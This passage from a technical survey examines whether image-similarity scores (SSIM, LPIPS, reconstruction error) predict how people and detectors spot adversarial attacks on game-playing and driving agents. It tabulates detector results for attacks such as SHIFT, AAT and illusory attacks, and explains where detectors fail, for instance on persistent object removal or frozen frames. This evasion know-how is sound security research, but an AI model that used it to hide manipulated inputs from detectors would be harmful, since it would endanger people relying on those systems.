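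Even when TOPIQ's average score for each of the six main attacks is compared with the average human rating of that attack's images, the rank correlation is only about 0.37. Six attacks are too few for a firm estimate, but one of them, ACA, points to a likely cause. It produces practically new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. ACA had the worst average TOPIQ score of the six, but people rated its images as the third most real. The participants had no original to compare with, so they had no reason to penalise a picture for departing from it.

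SSIM and LPIPS are both full-reference scores, so they measure how much an image differs from the original, not how realistic it looks. If the change is a little noise or warping, that difference is also what makes the image look wrong, and a score can predict both. But an attacker who replaces content can produce an image that differs greatly from the original and still looks realistic.

The experiments also differed in their photographs, viewing times and attacks, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the results. Having people judge the same altered images with and without the originals would separate the effect of seeing the originals from the other effects. Neither study tested reconstruction error, so neither is evidence on whether an autoencoder's error matches people's judgments of realism.

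### Later tests of noise

More recent work confirms that a perturbation budget is a poor guide to visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that answer questions about images. Viewers judged 25 clean and 25 altered images one at a time. They identified 42 per cent of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4 per cent at 8/255. They also made more mistakes on clean images at the smaller budget, which suggests they were guessing more often.

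In a second test, ten people each saw 40 images and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They had been told that half the images were altered, but all of them were. They chose 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another and about 30 per cent from each of the remaining two, although all four attacks had the same budget. Because each person had to choose half the images, the four percentages had to average 50. The 30 per cent therefore shows how altered those images looked compared with the others, not how often people detected the attacks.

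*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, draws more cautious conclusions from SSIM and LPIPS. Its images have an average SSIM of 0.85 and an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at a budget of 8/255, and averages of 0.47 and 0.40 at 32/255. The paper treats these values as measurements of distortion and does not call even the smallest perturbations imperceptible. Papers on attacks against agents could adopt the same wording.

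### Game frames and driving video

All of these experiments used still photographs rather than an agent's observations. SCOOTER's researchers told participants to rate greyscale pictures as modified, and removed computer-rendered images from the set of real ones. Under those rules, every genuine frame that Sun and colleagues' agents receive would count as fake. The three recolouring attacks would also be much less visible in greyscale.

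The underlying definition transfers more easily. Fazlija and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if people rate its images about as real as images from the same source, whatever that source is. For Freeway, the baseline would be genuine Freeway frames. The viewers would need to know the game, because a newcomer would not know when a car is in an impossible place.

An attack could be either easier or harder to notice in video than in a still image. SCOOTER's participants spent six to eight seconds on each image. A camera running at twenty frames a second delivers at least 120 frames in that time, so a viewer could easily miss a small flaw in one of them. But noise that changes with every frame may shimmer, and an object's sudden disappearance may draw attention. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment removes the cue of sudden disappearance by showing a blank screen between pictures. Psychologists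 have found that such interruptions can hide even large changes, an effect known as change blindness, so the experiment might underestimate how noticeable a disappearing pedestrian would be in a video.

Franzmeyer and colleagues included a human inspection test of their attacks on agents. To validate SSIM or LPIPS as tests of realism, researchers would also need to compare the scores with people's judgments of individual clips. These should include clips with removed objects, invented objects and noise, with genuine clips as a baseline. One group of viewers could see only what the agent sees, and another could see the clean video too.

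Such an experiment could show what those viewers notice under those conditions, but not whether the environment could have produced a frame, because people accept some impossible images and reject some real ones. In SCOOTER, even real photographs averaged at most about 1 on a scale that runs to 2. For a game or simulator, researchers can identify some impossible frames by checking them against the rules, for example by counting the balls in Pong. Human judgment is most useful where no such rules exist, as with footage from a real street.

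## Tests of the same attacks against detectors

A detector can check every camera frame a driving agent receives, even when no passenger is watching. Papers on attacks often treat a good SSIM, LPIPS distance or reconstruction error as a sign that such a detector would miss the attack. A few papers report both these scores and detector results for the same attacks, which makes it possible to check whether the scores predict detection.

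### Two detectors in Freeway

Sun and colleagues ran two detectors on both versions of SHIFT and on nine other attacks in Freeway. Both detectors use the Wasserstein distance between consecutive observations, and neither uses reconstruction error, SSIM or LPIPS.

One detector uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Suppose five distances from clean play, in thousandths, are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.5. Their median is 0.8. They differ from it by 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, and the median of those differences, 0.1, is the MAD. Sun and colleagues set the limit at the median plus five times the MAD, which would be 1.3 here. The detector raises an alarm only when three consecutive distances exceed the limit, so the single value of 1.5 would not trigger one.

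The other detector, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up deviations that may be too small to look suspicious alone. In its standard form, the running total at step t is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − drift)

where zₜ is the amount by which the latest distance exceeds its normal value. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. Sun and colleagues used a drift of 1.5 and a threshold of 3. They don't give the units, but raw distances in Freeway are around 0.0008, so they must have rescaled them for an alarm to be possible. If z counts standard deviations, an excess of 2 at every step adds 0.5 each time and causes an alarm at the seventh step. A single excess of 5 causes one immediately, while a permanent excess of 1.4 never does.

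These rules can miss some attacks. If an attacker removes a pedestrian and keeps him out of every later frame, only the distance between the last frame with him and the first without him is unusual. The MAD rule needs three unusual distances, so it cannot detect this. It also has no lower limit on distance, so it would accept a frozen picture indefinitely. CUSUM could detect the removal if the jump in distance were large enough, but removing a figure that fills 1 per cent of the frame causes little change in brightness.

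Sun and colleagues ran the detectors only on the version of SHIFT that attacks every frame, though they also report rewards for a version that attacks a quarter of the frames. When SHIFT-O skips a frame, the agent receives the true one, so a fake car could appear and disappear, producing several unusual distances in a row. Attacking less often might therefore make SHIFT-O easier to detect.

### Scores and alarms side by side

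The two detectors agreed on all eleven attacks. Both raised an alarm for five of them, and neither did for the other six:

| Attack | Alarm | Reconstruction error | SSIM | LPIPS | Wasserstein (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinBest noise, 1/255 | yes | 3.45 | 0.9965 | 0.0023 | 0.88 |
| PGD noise, 15/255 | yes | 4.36 | 0.7461 | 0.1669 | 1.63 |
| MinBest noise, 15/255 | yes | 5.35 | 0.6555 | 0.2155 | 1.75 |
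| PA-AD noise, 15/255 | yes | 6.06 | 0.5891 | 0.2368 | 1.34 |
| PA-AD-TC noise, 15/255 | yes | 6.01 | 0.5962 | 0.2373 | 1.63 |
| PGD noise, 1/255 | no | 3.45 | 0.9972 | 0.0018 | 0.81 |
| PA-AD noise, 1/255 | no | 3.47 | 0.9957 | 0.0027 | 0.82 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | no | 6.41 | 0.8237 | 0.0351 | 0.80 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | no | 9.32 | 0.6045 | 0.0741 | 0.80 |
| SHIFT-O | no | 1.02 | 0.9990 | 0.0008 | 0.89 |
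| SHIFT-I | no | 1.05 | 0.9904 | 0.0175 | 0.84 |

PGD and MinBest noise at 1/255 have the same reconstruction error, 3.45, but only MinBest caused an alarm. The one-pixel shift caused none, despite having the highest reconstruction error in the table and an SSIM of 0.60. A constant shift leaves the movement between frames almost unchanged, so it is hard to detect from movement alone.

Pairing each of the five attacks that caused an alarm with each of the six that did not gives 30 pairs. A score that predicted alarms perfectly would rate the attack that caused the alarm as worse in every pair. This is the same calculation as AUROC, with attacks in place of individual images, so 50 per cent is guessing. The table below gives the results for all 30 pairs, counting ties as half, and for two variations on the comparison:

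| Score | All 30 pairs | Without MinBest 1/255 | With blur and brightness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 18.5 (62%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 20.5 of 40 (51%) |
| SSIM | 24 (80%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| LPIPS | 26 (87%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Wasserstein distance | 29 (97%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |

Reconstruction error does only slightly better than guessing, largely because it rates the rotation and the shift as worse than every attack that caused an alarm. SSIM and LPIPS do better, but the thirty pairs make the evidence look stronger than it is, because four of the five alarms came from noise of 15/255. Without MinBest at 1/255, the comparison mostly tests whether a score can distinguish heavy noise from everything else.

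The last column adds two attacks that Sun and colleagues scored but did not run through the detectors: a blur, and a change in brightness and contrast. Their Wasserstein distances were 0.82 and 0.80, close to those of the attacks that did not set off the detectors. If these two would not have set them off either, reconstruction error does no better than guessing, and LPIPS no longer does better than SSIM. The ranking of the scores therefore depends partly on which attacks the researchers included.

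The Wasserstein distance predicts the alarms best, as expected, since both detectors use it. But its average doesn't predict every result. MinBest noise at 1/255 averaged 0.88 and caused an alarm, while SHIFT-O averaged 0.89 and did not. Sun and colleagues record only "detected" or "undetected" for each attack, without the number of episodes or the false-positive rate, so the MinBest alarm could have been false.

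A detector that used reconstruction error would have flagged a different set of attacks. Sun and colleagues call their own autoencoder a detector, and they cite earlier work by Xiong and colleagues (2022) that used one to identify and correct altered observations, but their table of alarms doesn't include an autoencoder. A developer would have to set the limit for an alarm by measuring clean frames, because reconstruction error is not a probability of attack. If clean frames average 3.45 with a standard deviation of 0.3, as the errors under faint noise suggest, a limit two standard deviations above the average would be 4.05. Judged by their averages, all the 15/255 noise attacks, the rotation and the shift would exceed this limit, but the 1/255 noise and SHIFT would not. Reconstruction error would predict this detector's alarms perfectly, since the detector uses the same measure, but the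 detector would disagree with the other two on three of the eleven attacks.

All of these results come from one game with a fixed background, and seven of the eleven attacks are variations on added noise. The results show that a poor score does not guarantee an alarm, but they are too few to establish how well any of the scores would predict alarms elsewhere.

### Averages and runs of frames

Average scores can hide the frames that cause alarms. Suppose one attack produces 200 frames that each have a reconstruction error of 3.45, and another produces 199 frames with an error of 3.40 and one with an error of 13.40. Both average 3.45, but a detector that flags any frame with an error above 4.05 would catch only the second attack.

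The length of an attack also matters. If a detector flags 1 per cent of the frames, and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of at least one flag in 200 frames is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attack can pass the detector on 99 frames out of 100 and still be very likely to cause an alarm within 200 frames, which is ten seconds of driving at twenty frames a second.

By the same arithmetic, a detector that flags 1 per cent of clean frames would raise a false alarm in 87 per cent of clean 200-frame episodes. Reducing that to 3 per cent would require a false-positive rate of about one frame in 6,600. A less drastic remedy is to raise an alarm only after three consecutive flags. The chance of such a run in 200 independent frames is about 0.02 per cent if the detector flags 1 per cent of frames, and about 16 per cent if it flags 10 per cent.

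Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and a detector that flags one will often flag the next. At the same flag rate, clustered flags appear in fewer episodes, but those episodes are more likely to contain three in a row. In the extreme case, where all the frames in an episode get the same result, a flag rate of 1 per cent gives a 1 per cent chance of an alarm, instead of the 87 per cent for independent frames. Clustering could also explain why MinBest noise caused an alarm and SHIFT-O, with almost the same average distance, did not, because the MAD rule raises an alarm only after three large distances in a row.

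### Detection rates for AAT

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of altered observations that two detectors caught. The paper's attack, AAT, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to choose the noise for each frame based on earlier frames and noise. Its training penalises large changes to the image, and an l2 limit keeps the noise small.

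The EPS-AD detector measures how far a statistic of an image, computed by adding noise to it, departs from the values for natural images. Layer Regression (LR) exploits the fact that attacks disturb some layers of a neural network more than others. He and colleagues ran both on 1,000 altered observations from each of nine attacks. The detection rates in Pong were:

| Attack | EPS-AD | LR |
|---|---|---|
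| FGSM | 83% | 77% |
| Skip | 74% | 54% |
| S-T | 69% | 68% |
| EDGE | 63% | 71% |
| TSGE | 53% | 39% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 64% |
| AAT | 45% | 35% |
| PIA | 44% | 41% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 43% | 34% |

The detectors rank the attacks in broadly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but they differ considerably on some. EPS-AD caught Skip, which attacks only selected frames, more often than it caught PA-AD, while LR did the reverse. Detection also varies by game, with EPS-AD catching 43 per cent of AdvRL-GAN's observations in Pong but 65 per cent in Seaquest.

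He and colleagues also give the mean squared error and SSIM of sample frames from six of these attacks, in Pong and in the helicopter game Chopper Command. They ran no detectors in Chopper Command, so only the Pong frames can be compared with detection rates. AAT made the smallest changes. AdvRL-GAN, which uses a generative network, had a much larger squared error but a high SSIM. Both detectors caught the two attacks at almost the same rate, so AAT's smaller squared error gave it no visible advantage. SSIM therefore fits the detection rates better than squared error does, but a few sample frames cannot establish a general relationship. Appearance can also be misleading, since He and colleagues describe EDGE's noise as well masked, yet both detectors caught more than 60 per cent of its observations.

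The paper concludes that AAT can effectively evade detection, but that depends on how often the detectors flag clean observations, which the paper doesn't report. If EPS-AD rarely flags a clean observation, a detection rate of 45 per cent is enough to expose an attacker who alters every frame. Treating the observations as independent, the chance of at least one flag in ten is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7 per cent. But if EPS-AD also flags 45 per cent of clean observations, it does no better than chance at detecting AAT.

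The tests also leave out the correlation between the noise in one frame and the next, which distinguishes AAT from most rival attacks. Both detectors examined one observation at a time. Each observation stacks the last four frames, so it contains a little history, but a detector that followed the noise through a whole game might recognise a correlated pattern more easily.

### A limit on every detector

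An attack that passes one detector may fail against the next. In *Illusory Attacks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Franzmeyer and colleagues set a limit that applies to every detector with access to the same information. They compare whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of what the agent observes and does. Write ρ(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ in normal operation and ρ′(τ) for its probability under attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

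KL(ρ‖ρ′) = average of log[ρ(τ) / ρ′(τ)] over normal trajectories

The divergence is zero only if every trajectory is as likely under attack as it is normally. An ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's reward as much as possible while keeping the divergence at or below ε.

The divergence limits detection because a detector's alarm depends only on the trajectory. If a detector flags a share α of normal trajectories and a share D of attacked ones, then

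α log(α/D) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − D)] ≤ KL(ρ‖ρ′)

With natural logarithms, a false-positive rate of 3 per cent and a divergence of 0.1, D is at most about 17 per cent for any detector. At a divergence of 0.01 the limit is about 6 per cent, and at zero the detector flags attacked trajectories exactly as often as normal ones. Divergence adds up over independent episodes, so if a defender waits for ten episodes with a divergence of 0.1 each, the total is 1 and the limit rises to about 69 per cent.

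SSIM, LPIPS and reconstruction error imply no limit of this kind. An attack that always brightens one corner pixel that is black in every clean frame could leave all three scores almost unchanged, but a detector that checks that pixel would catch every attacked frame. Conversely, an attacker could replace the true scene with an entirely different one that occurs just as often in normal play. SSIM against the true frame could then be very low, although no detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions could do better than chance.

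Avoiding detection in this strict sense makes an attack less effective. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' example, there are two starting situations, one twice as likely as the other. Always showing the agent the wrong one cuts its expected reward from 1 to 0 but is detectable. The undetectable attack shows the wrong situation every time the rarer one occurs and half the time the more common one occurs. The agent then sees each situation as often as it would without an attack, and its expected reward is 1/6.

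### Tests with a detector and with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For the detector, they used a method that Haider and colleagues published in 2023, which learns from normal trajectories and gives each step an anomaly score. They applied CUSUM to those scores and tuned it to flag 3 per cent of normal episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes that the detector flagged, with the agent's average reward in brackets:

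| Task | No attack | SA-MDP attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2 (−189) | 100 (−1,387) | 3.6 (−980) | 3.0 (−1,205) |
| CartPole | 3.2 (500) | 100 (9) | 3.7 (11) | 3.1 (30) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1 (2,595) | 100 (−1,644) | 0 (−241) | 2.9 (6) |
| Hopper | 2.8 (958) | 95.6 (−762) | 1.6 (−261) | 3.1 (679) |

SA-MDP is an ordinary attack that learns to minimise the agent's reward within a perturbation budget. It usually does more damage than the illusory attacks, but the detector flags it almost every time. The ε-illusory attacks in the table have the same budget, so the size of the perturbation cannot explain the difference in detection.

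In CartPole, at a smaller budget, a minimum-norm attack hardly hurt the agent, which still scored 485 out of 500, but the detector flagged 87 per cent of its episodes. Under the same budget, the ε-illusory attack cut the score to 13 and caused the detector to flag only 1.5 per cent of episodes. Neither the size of a change nor the harm it does therefore reliably predicts whether it will be detected.

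The low detection rates for ε-illusory attacks need two qualifications. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task, which gave these attacks an advantage against it. They also replaced the divergence during training with a simpler penalty, the squared distance between each false observation and the one the simulator would predict from the previous false observation. A low penalty means that a trajectory is predictable, which is different from being as likely as a normal one. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3.1 per cent of the normal ones. That gap suggests the attack made the observations too regular, and a detector that also flagged unusually low scores might catch it.

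The perfect illusory attack shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, then simulates every later observation from there using the environment's own rules. Each starting position in these tasks is as likely as its mirror image, so the false trajectories have the same distribution as real ones. SHIFT-I works similarly when it generates a false trajectory, but its diffusion model only approximates those rules.

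Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate-level students watched a normal video of CartPole and another of Pendulum, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. The researchers did not mention attacks. The students marked as different 34 per cent of normal clips, 32 per cent of clips with ε-illusory attacks and more than 80 per cent of clips with ordinary attacks.

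The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the normal and illusory clips, but this doesn't prove that the two looked alike. With about 120 answers for each, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, even if the answers were independent. The CartPole clips also lasted only ten frames, which gave viewers little time to notice a gradual departure from normal physics.

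### From control tasks to images

The observations in these four tasks contain at most 17 numbers, and the divergence is much harder to estimate for images. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error of a standard estimator shrinks only as N^(−4/(4+d)) for N samples in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes about 38 times as many samples for an observation of 17 numbers, and would take 2¹⁷⁶⁵ times as many for a frame of 7,056 independently varying pixels. Real frames vary in far fewer ways, but nobody knows exactly which.

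The training shortcut also requires the simulator's exact rules. An attacker on a real street would need a learned model to predict the next frame, and any systematic error in that model could reveal the attack. SHIFT, which Sun and colleagues built for images, aims for the weaker property that each false frame has a nonzero chance of coming next. A driving agent could therefore see one rare event after another in frames that all meet this condition, while the sequence as a whole gives a detector strong evidence of an attack.

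A detector can check the agent's actions instead of how the images look. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention one by Lin and colleagues (2017) that compares the agent's actions with those it would take on predicted frames, and one by Tekgul and colleagues (2021) that checks whether a sequence of actions is feasible. An attack has to change the agent's actions to do any harm, so a nearly perfect SSIM does not help it evade these checks.

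Even an attack with zero divergence is safe only from detectors that rely on the observations the attacker controls and the resulting actions. A second camera with its own connection could reveal the missing pedestrian immediately, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single true frame can expose SHIFT-I. Frame timing could also raise suspicion, because SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame on the researchers' workstation, while a camera running at twenty frames a second delivers one every 0.05 seconds.

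## Tests on AI-generated images, where low reconstruction error marks a fake

The detectors that Franzmeyer, He and Sun and their colleagues ran all look for abnormalities in the agent's observations. A defender could instead test whether an image generator produced the frame. Some detectors do this with reconstruction error, but they reverse the usual rule by flagging images with unusually low error.

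### Why a low error can be suspicious

In the earlier two-pixel example, the autoencoder replaced both pixels with their average, and every clean image had two equal pixels. Real photographs contain fine detail that a short code cannot hold, so suppose instead that the pixels of a clean image are only nearly equal:

| Image | Autoencoder's copy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.54), a real photograph | (0.52, 0.52) | 0.03 |
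| (0.52, 0.52), an output of the decoder | (0.52, 0.52) | 0 |
| (0.20, 0.80), unlike any clean image | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.42 |

An anomaly detector with an error limit of 0.1 would flag the last image and rate the decoder's output, which has an error of zero, as the most normal of the three. A detector of generated images would flag the decoder's output because of that zero error, since the autoencoder almost never reconstructs a real photograph exactly. Both flags would be correct.

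### How AEROBLADE works

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, applied this idea to latent diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion. These models first generate a short code by removing noise from it step by step, and a decoder then turns the code into a full image. Every image they produce therefore lies in the range of a decoder, and for many popular models that decoder is public. The detector has four steps:

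1. Pass the image through three autoencoders, taken from Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1.
2. Measure the distance between the image and each copy, using only the second of the five VGG layers in LPIPS.
3. Keep the smallest of the three distances.
4. Flag the image if that distance is below a threshold.

The test uses the smallest distance because the defender does not know which model produced the image, and that model's autoencoder should reconstruct it most accurately. LPIPS compares the image with its own reconstruction, so the defender does not need a clean original.

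Ricker and colleagues tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 real images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, and 1,000 images from each of seven generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky 2.1 and three versions of Midjourney. Its average precision had a mean of 0.992 across the generators. Average precision is 1 if every generated image ranks ahead of every real one, and about 0.5 for guessing when the two groups are the same size. With a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of real images, AEROBLADE caught between 96 and 99.9 per cent of each generator's images.

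The result depends heavily on how the detector measures distance:

| Distance between image and copy | Mean over seven generators | Stable Diffusion 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, second layer | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LPIPS, all five layers | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LPIPS, first layer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LPIPS, fifth layer | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SSIM | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Mean squared error | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Mean squared error is barely better than guessing at telling Stable Diffusion 1.1 images from real ones, while the second LPIPS layer separates them almost perfectly. Mean squared error ranks images in the same order as Sun and colleagues' l2 distance. The autoencoder's copies differ from real photographs mainly in fine detail, which has little effect on the later layers of LPIPS.

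### Simple images and altered regions

AEROBLADE is also subject to complexity bias, the tendency of simple images to have low errors. To measure it, Ricker and colleagues cut the images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and estimated each patch's complexity from its size as a JPEG file. The error rose with complexity much more in real images than in generated ones, so the two kinds differed most in detailed areas such as foliage or crowds. A plain area provides little evidence either way, and AEROBLADE has more trouble with generated logos than with generated street scenes. Freeway and Pong frames are closer to logos because they have large flat areas.

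The error can also show which part of an image is fake. Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to replace a rectangle in each of several real photographs, then mapped the error across the picture instead of averaging it. The replaced area had a much lower error than its surroundings and stood out most clearly where the scene was complex. An attacker who erases a pedestrian with such a model could leave a similar low-error patch, which averaging over the whole frame would dilute. The patch would be hard to see on plain asphalt, though, because real asphalt also has a low error.

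### The need for the exact autoencoder

AEROBLADE's average precision on images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 falls from 0.98 to 0.72 when it uses only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder, and to 0.54 when it uses only Kandinsky's. Midjourney has not published its autoencoder, but AEROBLADE detected Midjourney images almost perfectly with the one from Stable Diffusion 2, which suggests the two autoencoders are similar.

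Pandey (2026) found in *Déjà VAE* that a decoder similar to the generator's is often not enough to detect its images. He copied images with eight autoencoders and measured how far each copy was from its original in the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. With thresholds that flagged 5 per cent of real photographs, the generator's exact decoder detected 94 to 100 per cent of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, while near-identical decoders detected 7 to 42 per cent.

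The most striking case was Stable Diffusion XL, whose official release contains two versions of its autoencoder with only slightly different weights. When Pandey compared the generated images with real photographs shrunk to the same size, one version detected 7 per cent of the generated images and the other detected 100 per cent. He tried the second version only after the first had failed, so he had not chosen it in advance, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A paper that names only the family of an autoencoder may therefore leave out the detail that determines the result.

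Resizing weakens the evidence too, because a resized image is no longer the decoder's own output. When Pandey shrank Midjourney images to a quarter of their width before copying them, the AUROC of his measure fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Sun and colleagues' driving agent receives camera frames reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, so a defender looking for such traces would do better to examine the original camera image.

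### Results on newer generators and web images

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators released between 2022 and 2026. The newest included FLUX.2, HiDream-O1 and OpenAI's GPT Image-2. AEROBLADE scored exactly 50 per cent on all ten, the same as chance.

This result does not show that newer generators have eliminated the low error. AEROBLADE also scored 50 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose images it had ranked almost perfectly in the original tests. Hashmi and colleagues explain that AEROBLADE's default threshold put nearly all images in the same class. Average precision depends only on the ranking, so a detector can have excellent average precision and still classify images badly if its threshold is wrong. The benchmark also resized every image, which may have damaged the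 traces AEROBLADE relies on. The benchmark therefore shows that AEROBLADE failed on the 2025 and 2026 generators with its default settings, but not how it would perform with a new threshold and the right autoencoders.

Pandey did reset the threshold, using real images from each of three collections, and AEROBLADE still performed far worse than in 2024:

| Collection | Generated images flagged | Blurred real photographs flagged |
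|---|---|---|
| GenImage, eight generators | 57% | 48% |
| Synthbuster, nine generators | 9% | 25% |
| Chameleon, images from the web | 5% | 23% |

The threshold was meant to flag 5 per cent of ordinary real images, so the result on Chameleon is no better than guessing. These tests were harder than the original ones because some of the generators have no latent autoencoder, and because Pandey saved the GenImage and Synthbuster images as JPEG files before scoring them.

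A more basic problem, shown in the last column, is that blurring a photograph lowers its error, as it did with Yamaç and colleagues' variational autoencoder, and here a low error makes the photograph look generated. In another test, Pandey blurred real photographs until they had lost as much detail as their autoencoder copies. By a pixel-based error, the blurred photographs then looked more likely to be generated than the sharp ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. Blur from a wet camera lens could therefore set off this kind of detector without any attack.

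### DIRE and the file-format problem

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, had earlier used a whole diffusion model in place of an autoencoder. DIRE turns the image into noise over 20 steps, then reverses the process to rebuild it. Subtracting the rebuilt image from the original, pixel by pixel, gives an error map:

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

Here I is the conversion to noise and R is the reconstruction. A trained classifier takes the map as input, so DIRE can use the pattern of the errors as well as their size. The paper reported an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent on bedroom images from eight diffusion models.

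Ricker and colleagues traced that accuracy to a mistake in the data. The published error maps for real images were JPEG files, which lose some detail, while those for generated images were PNG files, which lose none. When they saved both kinds as JPEG, the accuracy of the published classifiers dropped from nearly 100 per cent to about 50. They then took 1,000 error maps of generated images and converted half to JPEG. The classifiers labelled almost all the JPEG maps as real and almost all the others as fake.

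The published accuracy is therefore not evidence that diffusion models copy their own images unusually well. Ricker and colleagues also found that adding one or two steps of noising and denoising to AEROBLADE changed little and that adding more made detection worse, which is a reason not to use the full process. A possible explanation, from *LaRE² (2024)*, is that errors can build up over the many steps until a poor copy reflects the procedure rather than the image. The paper also reports that DIRE takes more than two seconds per image on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, which is too slow to check every frame from a live camera.

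### SHIFT against DIRE

Sun and colleagues trained their own DIRE classifier on two kinds of game frame: clean ones, and ordinary ones from a diffusion model that was not attacking anything. They then ran it on SHIFT's frames. The table gives the percentage of frames that it flagged:

| Game | Ordinary diffusion frames | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.63 | 3.19 | 3.56 |
| Freeway | 95.46 | 4.15 | 4.72 |

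Sun and colleagues conjecture that policy guidance, their term for the push towards bad decisions, moves SHIFT's frames away from what the diffusion model would normally generate. The model would then reconstruct them less accurately, giving them a higher error that resembles that of clean frames. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the errors. SHIFT also corrects its frames with an autoencoder, which could explain some of the difference if the ordinary frames were not corrected too. Running SHIFT with each component switched off in turn would separate the two effects.

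A file-format mistake like the one in the original DIRE data is a less likely explanation. If Sun and colleagues saved SHIFT's frames the same way as the ordinary diffusion frames, a classifier that relied on the format would have flagged SHIFT's frames too.

The result shows that a detector can recognise one kind of generated frame and miss another from the same diffusion model. It is much weaker evidence of how hard SHIFT is to detect, because the classifier was trained only on frames without policy guidance. A defender who knew about SHIFT could add its frames to the training data. Sun and colleagues call the test an initial investigation. They don't report how many clean frames the classifier flags, so the rates of 3 to 5 per cent are as hard to interpret as the detection rates for AAT.

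### Reporting both tails

According to Sun and colleagues, the autoencoder that corrects SHIFT's frames copies them with low error, while the diffusion model in DIRE supposedly copies them with high error. These findings don't conflict, because each error depends on both the frame and the model that copied it. Readers can interpret a reconstruction error of 1.02 only if they know which model made the copy and what errors that model gives on clean frames.

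The same image can look more or less reproducible as generators improve. Hashmi and colleagues tried to reproduce 3,000 images from Reddit with several generators and set a separate threshold for each generator. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of the images closely enough, but the generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79.

A paper that uses reconstruction error should identify the exact version of the autoencoder, its training data, the pixel scale and the distance measure. It should also give the distribution of errors on clean frames not used in training, since an autoencoder may reconstruct its training frames better than new ones. Readers could then see what share of the attacked frames has errors below the normal range and what share has errors above it, which an average would hide.

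A detector can flag unusually low errors as well as unusually high ones. If errors on clean Freeway frames follow a normal distribution with the mean of 3.45 and standard deviation of 0.3 estimated earlier, a detector that flags the highest 5 per cent of clean frames has a limit of 3.94. One that flags the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent has limits of 4.04 and 2.86. SHIFT-O's average error of 1.02 is far below 2.86, so only the second detector would flag it.

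Adding the lower limit makes the detector less sensitive to high errors. Against an attack whose errors average 4.0 with the same spread, the one-sided rule would flag 57 per cent of frames and the two-sided rule 45 per cent. The lower limit would also cause false alarms on unusually simple clean frames, such as those of a foggy road. Comparing each frame with clean frames of similar content, as ARES does for high errors, would reduce these false alarms.

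The lower limit works best if the defender's autoencoder closely matches the attacker's, since Pandey's results suggest that even a slightly different one might not produce an unusually low error. An attacker who knows both limits can also aim for an error between them. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that AEROBLADE and its successors have a built-in weakness to deliberate evasion.

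## Experiments in which inputs are optimised against the score

A good score is weaker evidence of realism if the attacker knew which score the evaluator would use. SHIFT, for example, lowers its own reconstruction error while it generates a frame. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the detector or score it will face. Their experiments on reconstruction error and LPIPS measure how often adaptive attacks succeed and how much more they have to change the image.

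### MagNet and its defeat

Meng and Chen (2017) proposed *MagNet*, a defence for image classifiers that uses an autoencoder trained on clean images. MagNet rejects any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a limit. Otherwise, the classifier receives the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the input, since reconstruction can remove a small disturbance.

A companion test runs the classifier on both the input and its copy, and rejects the input if the two sets of probabilities differ too much. Meng and Chen added it because some adversarial images have a small reconstruction error. Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent sure that an altered picture of a cat shows a dog, but only 5 per cent sure when it sees the copy. That disagreement is good evidence of an attack, even though the two pictures may look almost the same. The test would be less useful if an attacker cleanly deleted a pedestrian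 from a frame, because the pedestrian would be missing from the copy too.

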